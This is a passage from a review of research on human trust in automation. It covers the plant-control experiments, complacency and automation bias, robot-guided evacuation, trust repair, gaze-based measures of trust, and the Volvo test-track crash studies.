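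Jieun Lee rebuilt the plant and ran the experiment twice with students in Japan. Neither group showed the expected order or its reverse.

| | Muir and Moray | Jieun Lee, first group | Jieun Lee, engineering students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators analysed | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Best predictor of trust, from early to late | Faith, dependability, predictability | Dependability throughout | Dependability, except for faith at the end of training |
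| Average score | 97.3% | 93.6% | 87.5% |
| Time with the pump on automatic | 11.7% | 63.9% | 26.9% |

*Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?* (Long, Lee and colleagues, 2020) also found in two experiments that dependability was the best early predictor, but its data partly overlap with Jieun Lee's.

None of these orders is well supported. With six to ten people, one unusual operator can change which of the three related ratings best predicts trust. The wording of the questions also favours dependability, because asking how far the operator can count on the pump to do its job is close to asking how far she trusts it. In Jieun Lee's first group, dependability ratings accounted for 86% to 92% of the variation in trust, about what one would expect if the operators had answered the same question twice.

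Jieun Lee suggests that people use automatic control more now than in the 1980s because automation has become familiar. But her two groups differ by 37 percentage points, more than her engineering students differ from Muir and Moray's. In the first group, three people used only the automatic mode and three used only manual control, so replacing one or two of them could have changed the average a lot.

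These operators also had an unusual amount of training. Jieun Lee's first group needed an average of 9.7 training sessions before the main experiment, while most people receive no training for a camera that chooses its own settings or a car that helps them park. Pak and Rovira (2017), in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust?*, warn that earlier results may not apply to consumer products like these.

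### How long a fault affects trust

Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment looked at trust from one trial to the next. Participants ran a simulated orange juice plant for 60 trials over three days and rated their trust from 1 to 10 after each trial. As Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues explain, a simple regression showed that trust depended on the plant's performance, measured as output divided by input, and on whether a fault occurred. That regression ignored the past, so Lee and Moray added the previous trial:

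$$T(t)=\phi_1 T(t-1)+A_1P(t)+A_1\phi_2P(t-1)+A_2F(t)+A_2\phi_3F(t-1)+a(t)$$

Here $T(t)$ is trust after trial $t$, $P$ is performance, $F$ is the occurrence of a fault, and $a(t)$ is random variation. $A_1$ and $A_2$ set how strongly performance and faults affect trust, and the three $\phi$ terms set how much of the previous trial carries over.

Suppose that $\phi_1$ is 0.8, a fault lowers an operator's trust by 2 points, and the other carry-over terms are zero. If the fault doesn't return, her trust after the next trial will still be 1.6 points lower than it would have been without the fault. The difference will be 1.3 points after the second trial and 0.2 points after the tenth. First impressions fade in the same way. With the same $\phi_1$, two operators who start 3 points apart and then have identical experiences will be only 0.3 points apart after ten trials.

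In the experiment, trust was lowest when a fault first appeared, then partly recovered even if the fault continued. Operators may have learned to work around the fault, which would have improved performance and therefore their trust. The equation can't confirm this because it describes how trust changed, not why. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues add that the equation applies only where someone has defined and measured performance and faults, which is easier in a simulated juice plant than on a road.

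### Trust against self-confidence

Lee and Moray's 1994 comparison of operators' trust with their self-confidence can be simplified to a rule. If $T$ is trust, $S$ is self-confidence and $b$ is a personal bias towards or against automation, the operator tends to use the automatic controller when

$$T-S+b>0$$

John Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, tested a version of this relation that also included memory from trial to trial. It accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in how much operators used three automatic controllers. A further experiment with different faults gave similar results. Some of this fit probably comes from the bias term, which can absorb any stable habit of an individual operator. But in the second experiment, the biases also matched people's general attitudes towards automation. So disposition can still affect what an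 experienced operator does, even if it no longer affects her trust in the particular machine much.

Jieun Lee's results with engineering students give weaker support. Ten operators each ran nine versions of the plant, giving 90 cases. In the 33 cases where trust exceeded self-confidence, the pump was on automatic for 31% of the time, compared with 25% in the 49 cases where self-confidence was higher. Manual adjustments differed more. Operators made an average of 19 in the first set of cases and 45 in the second. Trust alone had almost no correlation with time on automatic (0.09).

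The link may be weak partly because trust and self-confidence rose together during training, with a correlation of 0.63. An operator who learns how the plant works may gain confidence both in the controller and in herself. If both rise equally, the difference between them stays the same, and her behaviour may not change.

### Failures too rare to learn from

Learned trust can only be as accurate as the experience it is based on, and users of a reliable machine rarely see it fail. Suppose one car's steering fails on one trip in 1,000 and another's on one trip in 10,000. If the chance of failure on each trip is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ trips is $(1-p)^n$. After 500 trips, 61% of drivers of the first car will have seen no failure, as will 95% of drivers of the second. Most drivers of either car therefore have the same experience to judge by, although the first car is ten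 times as likely to fail. The 5% who have seen the second car fail may well trust it less than the 61% who have never seen the first car fail trust theirs.

Even when a user meets a problem, it may lower their trust only briefly. Jieun Lee reports that in Kraus's experiment on Level 3 cars, trust kept rising during error-free driving and fell only immediately after the rare requests to take over. The recovery may have been justified if a temporary fault caused the requests, but if the cause was a lasting limitation, such as an inability to handle roadworks, the driver should have remembered it the next time she approached them.

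Driving more corrects such errors only slowly. A driver is more likely to learn about a one-in-10,000 failure from records of many cars, or from knowing how the system works and where it was designed to operate, than from her own trips.

### Complacency and automation bias

People check automation less as they trust it more. Muir and Moray found this in their plant, and operators in the last of John Lee's four experiments monitored automation more often when they distrusted it. Checking somewhat less is sensible, since checking takes time and reliable automation needs less checking. *Complacency* is checking less than the system's reliability warrants.

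Complacent people are also less likely to discover that they are complacent. Suppose a driver's car drifts slightly out of its lane ten times a month. If she watches the road only half the time, she'll notice about five of these drifts, and the car will seem twice as reliable as it is. If she then watches even less, she'll notice fewer still. Watching the road is not a complete defence either, since drivers have crashed while looking at it.

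A trusting disposition does not necessarily make someone complacent. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman gave people a questionnaire intended to measure their potential for complacency, then had them monitor automation for failures. Lee and See report that when the automation's reliability was constant, high scorers detected 53.4% of the failures, while low scorers detected 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to a machine's ability, but say that this needs more research.

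*Automation bias* is giving a machine's output more weight than it deserves compared with other evidence. It can make someone miss a problem because no alarm sounded, or follow a recommendation she had good reason to reject. People made the second error in Schemmer and colleagues' hotel-review experiment, where they gave up about 28% of their correct first answers when the program wrongly contradicted them without an explanation. Ignorance alone can't explain these mistakes, since their first answers were right. But not every switch necessarily shows bias, because someone who had guessed the right answer had some reason to defer to a program she thought knew better.

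### Reacting to the wrong errors

People can also lose too much trust. Jieun Lee cites research by Dzindolet and colleagues suggesting that people who expect automation to be perfect may stop using it when it makes mistakes. Lee also cites work by Manzey and colleagues in which early errors lowered both trust and use. A new user has few other results to weigh against an early error. One mistake in the first ten cases makes a system look 90% accurate, even if the next mistake is 1,000 cases away.

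Trust also depends on the kind of error. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues cite a finding by Madhavan and colleagues that people judge automation more harshly when it fails at easy tasks than at difficult ones. This would be reasonable if the same tasks were difficult for machines and people. If a colleague mistook a tanker for a fishing boat in clear weather, the harbour operator would be right to doubt him in fog. But a program might make that mistake because of an odd reflection and still identify ships in fog better than she does.

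Jieun Lee's first pasteurisation experiment shows that trust can be a poor guide to which faults harm performance. Operators rated their trust in the pump at an average of 83.0 out of 100 when its display was accurate and 74.9 when the display erred at random, yet the display errors had no reliable effect on how much milk they pasteurised. Operators scored lower when the pump constantly delivered 10% too much (90.8%) than when its flow varied at random (95.1%), but the constant error did not reliably lower trust. The engineering students showed the same pattern. With so few operators, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of the pump fault on trust, but Muir and Moray had also found that signs of incompetence reduced trust even when they did not affect the plant's overall performance.

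People adjust their trust according to the faults they can see. A jittery display is easy to notice, but a pump that always delivers too much may look normal. Designers could therefore improve calibration by making harmful faults more visible. Smoothing the display would raise trust without making the plant any better.

### When doubts spread between parts of a system

A fault in one function is not always evidence of a fault in another. Muir and Moray found that distrust of one function of a component spread to another function of the same component, but not to an independent component or to other systems. In Jieun Lee's study, engineering students rated their trust in the pump's control and in its display separately. Trust in the control averaged 80.8 when the display was accurate and 69.0 when the display erred at random, although the control worked no worse. Errors in the control also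 lowered trust in the display, which averaged 71.1 when the pump responded exactly and 64.5 when the pump always delivered too much.

In calibration terms, these operators' trust lacked functional specificity. But part of the spread may have been reasonable. An operator sees what the pump is doing mainly through its display, so when the readings jump about, she can't easily tell whether the display or the pump is at fault, and it is fair to trust both less until she finds out. Jieun Lee's first group did not show this effect. She suggests that engineering training may make people more sensitive to the display, though the difference between such small groups may also be chance.

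### Rejecting algorithms that have made mistakes

*Algorithm aversion* is a tendency to reject an algorithm's judgement after seeing it err, even when it does better than the alternative. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) describes two of the experiments behind the idea. Dzindolet and colleagues had people look for a camouflaged soldier in photographs with help from an aid. People preferred their own judgements even though the aid was more accurate. Dietvorst and colleagues had people make forecasts and choose between their own and an algorithm's. People who saw the algorithm make a mistake lost more trust than people who saw a human make the same mistake.

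The comparison with a human is important, because people discount advice from each other as well. A common measure is the *weight of advice*, which is how far someone moves from her first estimate $A$ towards a recommendation $R$ when she gives her final estimate $B$:

$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{B-A}{R-A}$$

If someone first estimates 40, hears a recommendation of 60 and settles on 46, she has moved three tenths of the way to the recommendation, so the weight is 0.3. This is about the average in studies of advice, many of which used human advisers. So someone who gives little weight to an algorithm may simply prefer her own judgement to anyone else's. People with the same average weight can also behave very differently. Someone who ignores advice 70% of the time and adopts it completely the other 30% has the same average as someone who always moves three tenths of the way.

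To separate these patterns, Love and colleagues asked 89 people to make many similar judgements. Each person estimated the proportions of orange and blue in a field of dots, saw a machine's estimate, revised her own, and then saw the correct answer. The researchers wanted to know whether advice far from a person's first estimate makes her doubt the machine or herself. Some people showed one tendency or the other, but the most common pattern was simple averaging, in which a person moves a similar fraction of the way towards the advice however far it is from her first estimate.

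Averaging works well when the person and the machine are about equally accurate and make different mistakes, because their errors partly cancel out. It works badly when the machine occasionally makes huge errors. If someone whose first estimate is correct always moves halfway towards the machine's advice, advice that is 4 points too high moves her by 2 points, and advice that is 40 points too high moves her by 20. She only partly trusts the algorithm, but she trusts its absurd advice as much as its plausible advice.

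These judgements took seconds and little was at stake, so the finding may not extend to someone weighing a chatbot's long answer. Questionnaires about chatbots are also a poor substitute for watching what people do, because a user who says she doesn't much trust a chatbot may still use its answer without checking. Love and colleagues cite an experiment by Schmitt and colleagues in which people answered reading-comprehension questions with help from a conversational bot. Participants' stated trust differed so much from their behaviour that Schmitt and colleagues called the mismatch a "trust reliance paradox". *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also found that ratings and behaviour were only loosely related.

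### Following a robot through smoke

Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) expected people to stop following a robot that had already led them astray. They tested this in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, using artificial smoke and a fire alarm. The study had 42 volunteers, most of them college students, according to Georgia Tech's account, *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*

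Each volunteer followed a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a meeting room, to fill in a survey and read an article. A hidden researcher controlled the robot. For some volunteers, it first went into the wrong room and circled twice. For several others, it stopped moving, and an experimenter said it had broken down. Once the volunteer was in the meeting room with the door closed, the researchers filled the corridor with smoke, which set off the alarm. When the volunteer opened the door, the robot was now brightly lit and pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. The way the volunteer had come in was marked with exit signs.

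Robinette reported that all the volunteers followed the robot, no matter how well it had performed before. People questioned its directions only in versions of the experiment where it made obvious errors during the emergency. Even then, some of them followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

The researchers thought the robot might have become an authority figure under time pressure. In their earlier simulations, which had no realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. But the experiment also differed from the simulations in using a physical robot in a real building. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports other explanations the researchers considered. Participants may have realised that they were in no real danger, followed the robot out of politeness, or thought they had to follow it to complete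 the experiment. Young students may also trust technology more than other people do.

Deference to the experimenter is hard to rule out. The volunteers had agreed to follow this robot a few minutes earlier, and its new directions could easily have seemed part of the same task. If they were doing what the study seemed to require, they might have followed the robot even if they thought it was useless. But some hesitated when it made obvious errors in the smoke, so not all of them were prepared to follow it anywhere.

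People may also have thought the robot's earlier mistakes were irrelevant. A robot that can't find a meeting room might still be able to lead people to a fire exit, particularly if it is labelled as an emergency guide. After a breakdown, a robot that is moving and lit up again may look repaired. Following it would still have been a mistake if its directions were wrong, but people who did so had not necessarily ignored what they had seen.

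A volunteer with serious doubts may still have followed the robot because she saw no better option in the smoke. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people may follow an unreliable robot in an apparent emergency, but weaker evidence that they do so because they trust it.

A later study by Wagner, one of the same researchers, and colleagues used a virtual building. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020), a robot directed people one way while a crowd of animated characters went another. People were more inclined to follow the robot when it explained its directions. The study doesn't replicate the original, because participants didn't have to walk through smoke or worry about offending an experimenter in the corridor. But it raises a practical problem, because a robot with the wrong exit in its map can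 explain its choice as fluently as one with the right exit.

### Repairing trust

Trust recovers fully after a fault in some experiments but not in others. In Lee and Moray's juice plant experiment, trust did not fully return to its earlier level, but Jieun Lee cites driving studies by Hergeth, Körber and their colleagues in which further experience restored it fully. She lists possible reasons for the difference, including the size of the fault, when and where it occurs, and how much people know about it.

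Researchers have also tried to speed up the recovery of trust by having the machine apologise. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025), 30 people worked with a four-legged robot on two tasks modelled on construction work. In one, the robot fetched foam bricks while participants built a small wall. In the other, it counted the bricks left in a storage area, and participants used its count in a further task. The robot showed a glad face and gave a brief confirmation when it succeeded. When it failed, it showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. Participants rated their trust repeatedly on a 14-item questionnaire.

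Success raised trust and failure reduced it sharply. After the apology, trust recovered by 44% in the delivery task and 38% in the counting task. Some of this trust might have returned anyway as the surprise wore off, so measuring the apology's effect would require a comparison with people who saw the same failure and received no apology. The youngest participants' trust changed more but for less time, while people in their mid-twenties showed the most lasting recovery. With only 30 participants divided by age, these differences could easily be due to chance.

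Most of the recovery in the trust score came from questions about interaction and communication, while ratings of the robot's competence recovered only partly. This seems a sensible response to an apology, which may show that a robot can detect its mistakes but doesn't show that it has become better at counting bricks. A single trust score can hide this difference, because it may rise when the robot becomes more pleasant to deal with, even if it is no more competent.

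Whether the recovery is desirable depends on how far trust fell. If participants overreacted to one failure by a robot that rarely fails, an apology may bring their trust closer to the robot's actual reliability. If the robot failed because it can't detect bricks in poor light, it will fail again in the same conditions, and a participant who trusts it again will be worse off than one who counts the bricks herself.

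## Where people look

A driver who doubts her car's steering will probably look up from her phone more often than one who trusts it. Researchers have therefore tried to estimate trust from gaze. This assumes that people check what they don't trust, that their checking shows in where they look, and that little else affects where they look. If all three are true, a driver who watches the road less trusts the car more.

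Muir and Moray's operators monitored the pump less as they trusted it more. But a driver may also stop watching the road because she is sleepy or has an urgent message to answer, and she may stare at the road while thinking about something else.

### How researchers measure gaze

When people look at a scene, their eyes rest on one spot, usually for a fraction of a second (a *fixation*), then jump to another (a *saccade*). An eye tracker uses cameras to measure gaze direction many times a second. Researchers divide the view into *areas of interest*, such as the road, the mirrors and a phone, and define a *glance* as the period from when the eyes enter an area until they leave it.

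Glance frequency is how often the eyes visit an area, and dwell time is the total time they spend there. *Per cent road centre* is the share of time they spend on the area straight ahead. Frequency and dwell time can give different pictures of how much a driver monitors the road. A driver who looks at the road twelve times a minute for one second each time has the same dwell time as a driver who looks three times a minute for four seconds. Both watch the road 20% of the time, but the first driver's glance frequency is four times as high. If the glances are evenly spaced, the first driver looks away for four seconds at a time and the second for 16.

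Even good eye trackers leave some doubt about what a person is looking at. In *Measuring Driver Perception*, Stapel, El Hassnaoui and Happee (2020) used four cameras that recorded gaze 60 times a second, and after calibration the direction was typically accurate to 1.2 degrees. An error of that size is about a metre at 50 metres, so a glance at a cyclist could be recorded as a glance at the car beside her. Many researchers avoid eye trackers and have someone note the direction of each glance from video of the driver's face. This is accurate enough to tell whether a driver is looking at the road or a phone, but not which road user the driver is looking at.

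### Evidence that people watch trusted systems less

Hergeth and colleagues tested the link between gaze and trust in a driving simulator in 2016. Their 35 participants worked on a visually demanding task while the car drove itself. People who reported more trust looked up less often to monitor the automation, and when trust rose over the session, monitoring tended to fall. The researchers suggested that gaze could reveal trust "with further refinement".

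Lu and Sarter (2019) compared automation that was right 95% of the time with automation that was right only 50% of the time. Participants looked at the less reliable automation more often and for longer. This is consistent with unreliability lowering trust and low trust leading to checking. But less reliable automation also gives people more errors to find and correct, so they might look at it more even if their trust had not changed. Telling some participants how reliable the automation was also affected their trust and how they searched the display. This is better evidence of a link between trust and looking behaviour, because the information alone does not create extra errors to correct.

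In *How the initial level of trust in automated driving impacts drivers' behaviour*, Manchon, Bueno and Navarro (2022) sent a trust questionnaire to 90 people and invited the 20 most trusting and the 20 most distrustful to a driving simulator. The simulated car had Level 4 automation, which can bring the car to safety if nobody takes over. It drove itself on a motorway for about half an hour, and the participants could read, text or play games. The distrustful drivers spent 43.4% of their time watching the road, compared with 28.3% for the trusting drivers.

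The groups differed by 15 percentage points in how much they watched the road, but drivers within each group also differed a lot. After allowing for changes during the drive, group membership accounted for about 11% of the variation in watching time, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.34. That correlation is too high for drivers in general, because the researchers left out everyone with middling trust. If trust among the original 90 followed a bell curve, a correlation of about 0.26 between trust and watching time across all of them would have been enough to produce the difference between the groups. Trust would then account for about 7% of the variation in watching time, which is enough to be useful for comparing groups but too little to judge one driver reliably.

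The two groups also did not differ reliably in how often they looked at the road, although the distrustful drivers watched it for longer in total. Hergeth and colleagues had found a difference in frequency, so a system that estimated trust by counting glances might work in one study's simulator and fail in the other's.

Changes over the drive are also hard to interpret. Both groups watched the road less in the second ten minutes than in the first, and both trusted the car more at the end of the drive than at the start. But the distrustful drivers' average trust rating was 3.30 out of 6 just before the second ten minutes and 3.25 just after, so their trust does not seem to have risen while their monitoring was lower. They gave both ratings immediately after the car braked hard for roadworks or a slow lorry, which may have hidden a rise. Manchon and colleagues suggest that drivers may also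 have become used to the simulator, which would have made them watch the road less regardless of how much they trusted the car.

Researchers have begun to apply the method beyond cars. *Gaze-informed signatures of trust and collaboration in human-autonomy teams* (2025) used several gaze measures to predict people's trust in automated partners during a shared real-time task. The measures included how often people looked back at the same place and how far their eyes travelled in total.

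### Other reasons for looking

Drivers also change where they look when nothing about the automation has changed. Louw and Merat (2017), in *Are you in the loop?*, put 60 people in a simulated Level 2 car. One group had a normal view, another had light fog, and a third had fog so heavy that it was effectively an opaque screen. The last group had the same opaque screen with a visual task displayed on it. Drivers looked around more when the screen blocked the road, but their gaze became concentrated again when the screen displayed a task. A program that treated scattered gaze as a sign of low trust would report large differences in trust between these groups, even though only the view and the task differed.

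*Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information* summarises earlier findings that in hands-off Level 2 driving, people's gaze is more scattered, and they look less at the centre of the road and at places where hazards may appear. Some of this may reflect trust, but some may happen because a person who isn't steering no longer needs to look where she would steer. A program that compared a driver's gaze with the automation on to her gaze in manual driving could therefore overestimate her trust.

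Not steering can also give people a reason to look more. A driver who is steering knows where the car will go next partly because she has just turned the wheel. *Drivers use active gaze to monitor waypoints during automated driving* suggests that automation removes this information, leaving the driver less certain of the car's path. In that study, drivers followed each point on the road ahead for a shorter time during automated driving, perhaps because they needed to sample new points more often. Such a driver may be happy with how the car steers and look only to find out what it is doing.

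### How much checking is enough

Even when someone checks a system less because she trusts it more, her gaze alone doesn't show whether she trusts it too much. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki made this objection to studies that called people complacent because they missed faults. Someone with several things to watch can't watch any of them all the time, so even an ideal supervisor would miss some faults. They argued that researchers can call someone complacent only if she checks less often than an ideal supervisor would under the same conditions. Researchers therefore have to work out the ideal checking rate.

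A simple version of the calculation uses a control room operator who has to interrupt other work to check a pump. Each check costs $k$, faults begin at a rate of $\lambda$ per hour, and every hour that a fault goes unnoticed costs $C$. If she checks every $\tau$ hours, a fault will on average last for half that interval before she notices it. Checks and unnoticed faults together cost her plant

$$\text{cost per hour}=\frac{k}{\tau}+\frac{\lambda C\tau}{2}$$

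and this is lowest when the interval is

$$\tau^*=\sqrt{\frac{2k}{\lambda C}}$$

Suppose each check takes €0.50 of the operator's time, the pump fails once in 100 hours, and an unnoticed fault wastes €1,600 of milk an hour. The total cost is lowest, at €4 an hour, when she checks every 15 minutes. It rises to €5 if she checks every 30 minutes and €6.67 if she checks every five, so checking too often can cost more than checking too rarely.

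| Conditions | Best interval between checks |
|---|---|
| As above | 15 minutes |
| The pump fails only once in 400 hours | 30 minutes |
| Her other work is worth four times as much | 30 minutes |
| An unnoticed fault costs four times as much | 7.5 minutes |

An eye tracker could record one look every 30 minutes in any of the three rows, but the explanation would differ. In the first row, the operator is complacent. In the second, she has adjusted correctly to a better pump. In the third, she trusts the pump no more than before but is rightly busy with something else.

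The calculation also shows why a missed fault is weak evidence of complacency. If some faults clear by themselves after five minutes, an operator who checks every 15 minutes will miss two thirds of them, even though she is checking as often as she should.

The right checking rate is harder to work out for driving than for pumps. A braking lorry leaves the driver only seconds to react, so the danger of not looking rises steeply after a short delay, and drivers need to look more often when traffic gets closer together or the road starts to bend. Drivers also rarely know how often their car's automation fails. In a simulator, an experimenter can set the traffic, the road and the failure rate, then compare how often each person checks with the best possible rate. A study that reports only that trusting drivers looked less doesn't show whether they looked too little, too much or about the right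 amount.

### Looking without noticing

Monitoring is useful only if people take in what they look at. Stapel and colleagues tested this on real streets in Delft. Thirteen people drove manually through 91 left turns at busy junctions while the car recorded their gaze and the positions of other road users. After each turn, the driver parked and picked out the cars, cyclists and pedestrians they recognised from a set of pictures. Some of these road users had just been at the junction, while others came from an earlier recording at the same place.

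Drivers had looked directly at 72.8% of the road users who mattered for the turn, meaning that their gaze had passed within two degrees of them. Afterwards, they recognised only 36.1% of the relevant road users. A direct look made surprisingly little difference. Drivers recognised 40% of the relevant road users they had looked at directly and, based on the study's counts, 34% (33 of 96) of those they had not. They were not just guessing, because they recognised 18% of all the road users who had never come within ten degrees of their gaze, compared with 6.7% of the pictures from the earlier recording.

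The researchers then tried to predict from eight gaze measures which road users a driver would recognise. A program that always answered "not recognised" would have been right 70.7% of the time, and the gaze measures raised this only to 72.8%. The same measures predicted which road users mattered for the turn with 73% accuracy, compared with 50% for a program that always gave the same answer. In this experiment, gaze was a better indicator of what drivers were trying to keep track of than of what they would remember.

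Stapel and colleagues say that the test must underestimate what drivers were aware of, so these figures don't show that drivers failed to notice two thirds of the traffic. About a minute passed between the junction and the test, the pictures showed little of the surroundings, and nobody drove unsafely. A driver may well see a silver Toyota, give way to it and be unable to pick it out from other silver cars a minute later. Still, drivers can notice things from the corner of the eye, so counting only direct looks can miss some of what they are aware of, and forgetting doesn't account for this problem.

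Noticing a hazard doesn't guarantee a prompt response either. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* compared responses to the same simulated hazards with and without automation. Drivers with automation began to steer or brake significantly later. When they first looked at the hazard differed in only one version of one event, in which a pedestrian on the left did not step into the road, and the researchers suspect that this difference was a false positive. A camera that recorded only when drivers first looked would have missed most of automation's effect.

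### The Volvo test-track experiments

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three Swedish experiments on what keeps a supervising driver ready to act, and provides striking evidence that watching the road is not enough. The 106 drivers were all Volvo employees, though none worked on developing automated driving. Each sat at the wheel for half an hour on a track with no other traffic, while the car steered and kept its distance behind another car at up to 70 km/h. Then the car in front swerved around an object in the lane, either a balloon shaped like a stationary car or a full rubbish bag. The object had come into view about 11 seconds before the drivers would reach it, but the car in front soon hid it again and swerved with only about three seconds left.

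In the first experiment, 30 drivers were told that the car could drive itself for the whole trip but that they should supervise it, and they got no reminders to do so. All of them looked away from the road for more than two seconds at least once, 11 looked away for more than eight seconds, and the longest glance away lasted 39.6 seconds. One driver was asleep when the object appeared. The car braked by itself, so nobody hit anything, and only six drivers steered. The drivers rated their trust in the car's ability to handle the situation at about 6 out of 7. They were right to trust that the car would stop, although they had neglected their task of supervising it.

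The second experiment had no automatic braking. Its 16 drivers read a two-page manual on the car's limitations and their duty to supervise it. A researcher in the back seat watched a video of the driver's face and triggered a dashboard message if the driver looked away for more than 3.4 seconds at a time, or for most of a 12-second period. These measures worked well for gaze, as nobody looked away for more than eight seconds. Nobody reported extreme sleepiness.

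Halfway through the drive, the car drifted into the next lane. Six of the 16 drivers did nothing, and the car eventually steered itself back. Fifteen minutes later, five drivers hit the rubbish bag, although all five had their eyes on the road ahead throughout the last five seconds. One explained, "I thought the car would steer away from the bag." Drivers who did nothing during the drift may have seen it as another example of the car correcting itself rather than as a warning.

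The 60 drivers in the third experiment had classroom training about a week beforehand, including examples of things the car would not brake for. They also received reminders to watch the road, and half of them had to keep their hands on the wheel. Sixteen of the 60 still crashed, eight into the balloon car and eight into the bag. Across the second and third experiments, 21 of 76 drivers, or 28%, crashed into something they were looking at.

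In the third experiment, drivers who had to hold the wheel crashed no less often than those who didn't (nine of 30 compared with seven of 30). Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, examined the recordings of both experiments in detail and found no benefit in timing either. The typical driver who had to hold the wheel began steering 1.31 seconds before reaching the object, compared with 1.58 seconds for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With only 30 drivers in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. Holding the wheel may also help in other emergencies, such as when the automation suddenly steers the wrong way.

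After the encounter, all the drivers rated how much they had trusted the car to handle it, from 1 to 7. These ratings distinguished between the drivers much better than their hand or eye behaviour did.

| Trust in the car to handle the object | Drivers | Crashed |
|---|---|---|
| High | 46 | 21 |
| Middle | 4 | 0 |
| Low | 26 | 0 |

Pipkorn and colleagues also timed the first visible sign that each driver had noticed something unusual, such as a change of expression or a stretch of the neck. High-trust and low-trust drivers showed it at practically the same time, about 7.6 and 7.3 seconds before reaching the object. But high-trust drivers typically began steering 1.1 seconds before reaching it, compared with 1.9 seconds for low-trust drivers. The high-trust drivers seem to have noticed the problem just as early and then waited for the car to deal with it.

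The researchers attribute the delay to what the driver expects to see. As a car approaches an object, the object's image grows faster and faster in the driver's eyes. If she expects to have to brake herself, she soon reacts to this growth. If she expects the car to brake, she tolerates more of it before concluding that something is wrong, and by then it may be too late to steer. This explanation fits the timings, but the researchers did not test it directly. It also doesn't explain why 25 high-trust drivers avoided the object. These drivers tended to show surprise earlier than the high-trust drivers who crashed, but the difference was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

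The table shows an association between high trust and crashing, but Pipkorn and colleagues accept that it doesn't show that trust caused the crashes. The drivers rated their trust after they had either steered around the object or hit it, so what happened may have influenced their ratings. A driver who hit a rubbish bag without touching the wheel may have explained this to herself by deciding that she had trusted the car, while one who steered may have concluded that she hadn't trusted it much. A rating taken before the object appeared would have been better evidence, although asking about trust then might have put drivers on their guard.

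The setting may also have affected behaviour. The drivers knew that their employer was running the study and that a safety driver was in the back seat. Some said that hitting the object would probably not have been dangerous. As with the robot in the smoke-filled corridor, people may have relied on the researchers as well as on the machine. More of them might have steered on a public road. But the drivers who did steer knew all this too, so the setting alone can't explain why others didn't.

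### Staring ahead and looking away

Almost all the drivers were looking at the road in the final seconds, so this did not distinguish those who crashed. Their gaze over the previous half hour was more informative. *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (Tivesten, Victor and colleagues, 2019) analysed the complete drives of 54 participants and found three patterns associated with a higher risk of crashing: paying little attention to the road ahead, keeping gaze unusually concentrated on the road centre, and being slow to look up after a reminder.

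Looking away was the most common of these patterns and occurred in 70% of the drivers who crashed, which fits the idea that people who trust a car too much stop watching it. Concentrated gaze doesn't fit this idea, and a program that treated more time looking at the road as a sign of less trust would have classed the drivers who showed it as wary and safe. They may have been staring ahead while thinking of something else, or following the car in front without considering what they would do if it swerved, but the gaze data can't distinguish between these explanations.

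When watching the road centre too little and watching it too much are both risky, comparing averages can hide the link between gaze and crashing. In a hypothetical group of 30 drivers, ten watch the road centre 60% of the time, ten 80% and ten 98%. Five crash in the first group, one in the second and five in the third. On average, the drivers who crashed watched the road centre 79.1% of the time and the others 79.5%. A researcher who compared only these averages would conclude that gaze was unrelated to crashing, even though drivers in the first and third groups were five times as likely to crash as those in the second.

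Louw et al. (2016) used fog and extra tasks to distract 75 drivers to different degrees during simulated Level 2 driving. The distractions affected where drivers looked first when an event began to develop, but these differences disappeared within a second, and the groups did not differ in how often they crashed. Drivers who crashed in the first critical event moved their eyes erratically, neither staring at the road nor ignoring it.

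Tivesten and colleagues got their best results by combining all three of their warning signs, and report that one algorithm was very good at identifying the drivers who crashed. A rule can easily fit 54 particular drivers without working on others, so the algorithm would need testing on new ones. It also predicts crashes rather than measuring trust. Drowsy drivers who have little trust in the car may look up just as slowly as trusting drivers and need the warning as much.

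Once a car requires drivers to watch the road, most will do so whatever they think of the automation, as happened in the second Volvo experiment. The amount of time they spend looking at the road then shows mainly that they are obeying the reminders. How quickly they look up after a reminder still varies from driver to driver, which gives it an advantage as a measure of trust.

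## Hands, posture, distance, face and voice

A camera that records where a driver looks can also record her hands, posture and face. Researchers have tried to infer trust from all of these, often drawing on studies of conversation between people. Those studies need careful reading because the same gesture can be evidence for three different claims.

A salesman who crosses his arms while talking to a customer may doubt that she will pay, or he may be planning to cheat her. He may also just be cold, and the customer may still take him for a cheat. Researchers need different tests for whether crossed arms show that a person distrusts someone, show that he is dishonest, or make him look dishonest.

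| What the gesture might show | What a researcher has to compare it with |
|---|---|
| The sender trusts the other person | The sender's own rating, or what he expects the other person to do |
| The sender is trustworthy | What the sender goes on to do |
| Observers think the sender is trustworthy | The observers' ratings and choices |

Judging whether a driver trusts her car requires evidence for the claim in the top row. Evidence for the other two claims is easier to find, and people often cite it as if it supported the first.

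### Strangers playing for money

In *Computationally modeling interpersonal trust*, Lee, Knox and colleagues (2013) tried to predict how much people trust someone they have just met. They built on two earlier experiments led by their co-author David DeSteno, a psychologist.

In the first of these, 86 students formed 43 pairs of strangers. Each pair talked for five minutes, either face to face or by text chat, and then played a game in separate rooms. Each player had four tokens, each worth $1 if kept or $2 to the partner if given away. If both players gave away all their tokens, they earned $8 each, and if both kept them all, they earned $4 each. If one kept everything and the other gave everything, the first earned $12 and the second earned nothing. Players also predicted how many tokens they would receive.

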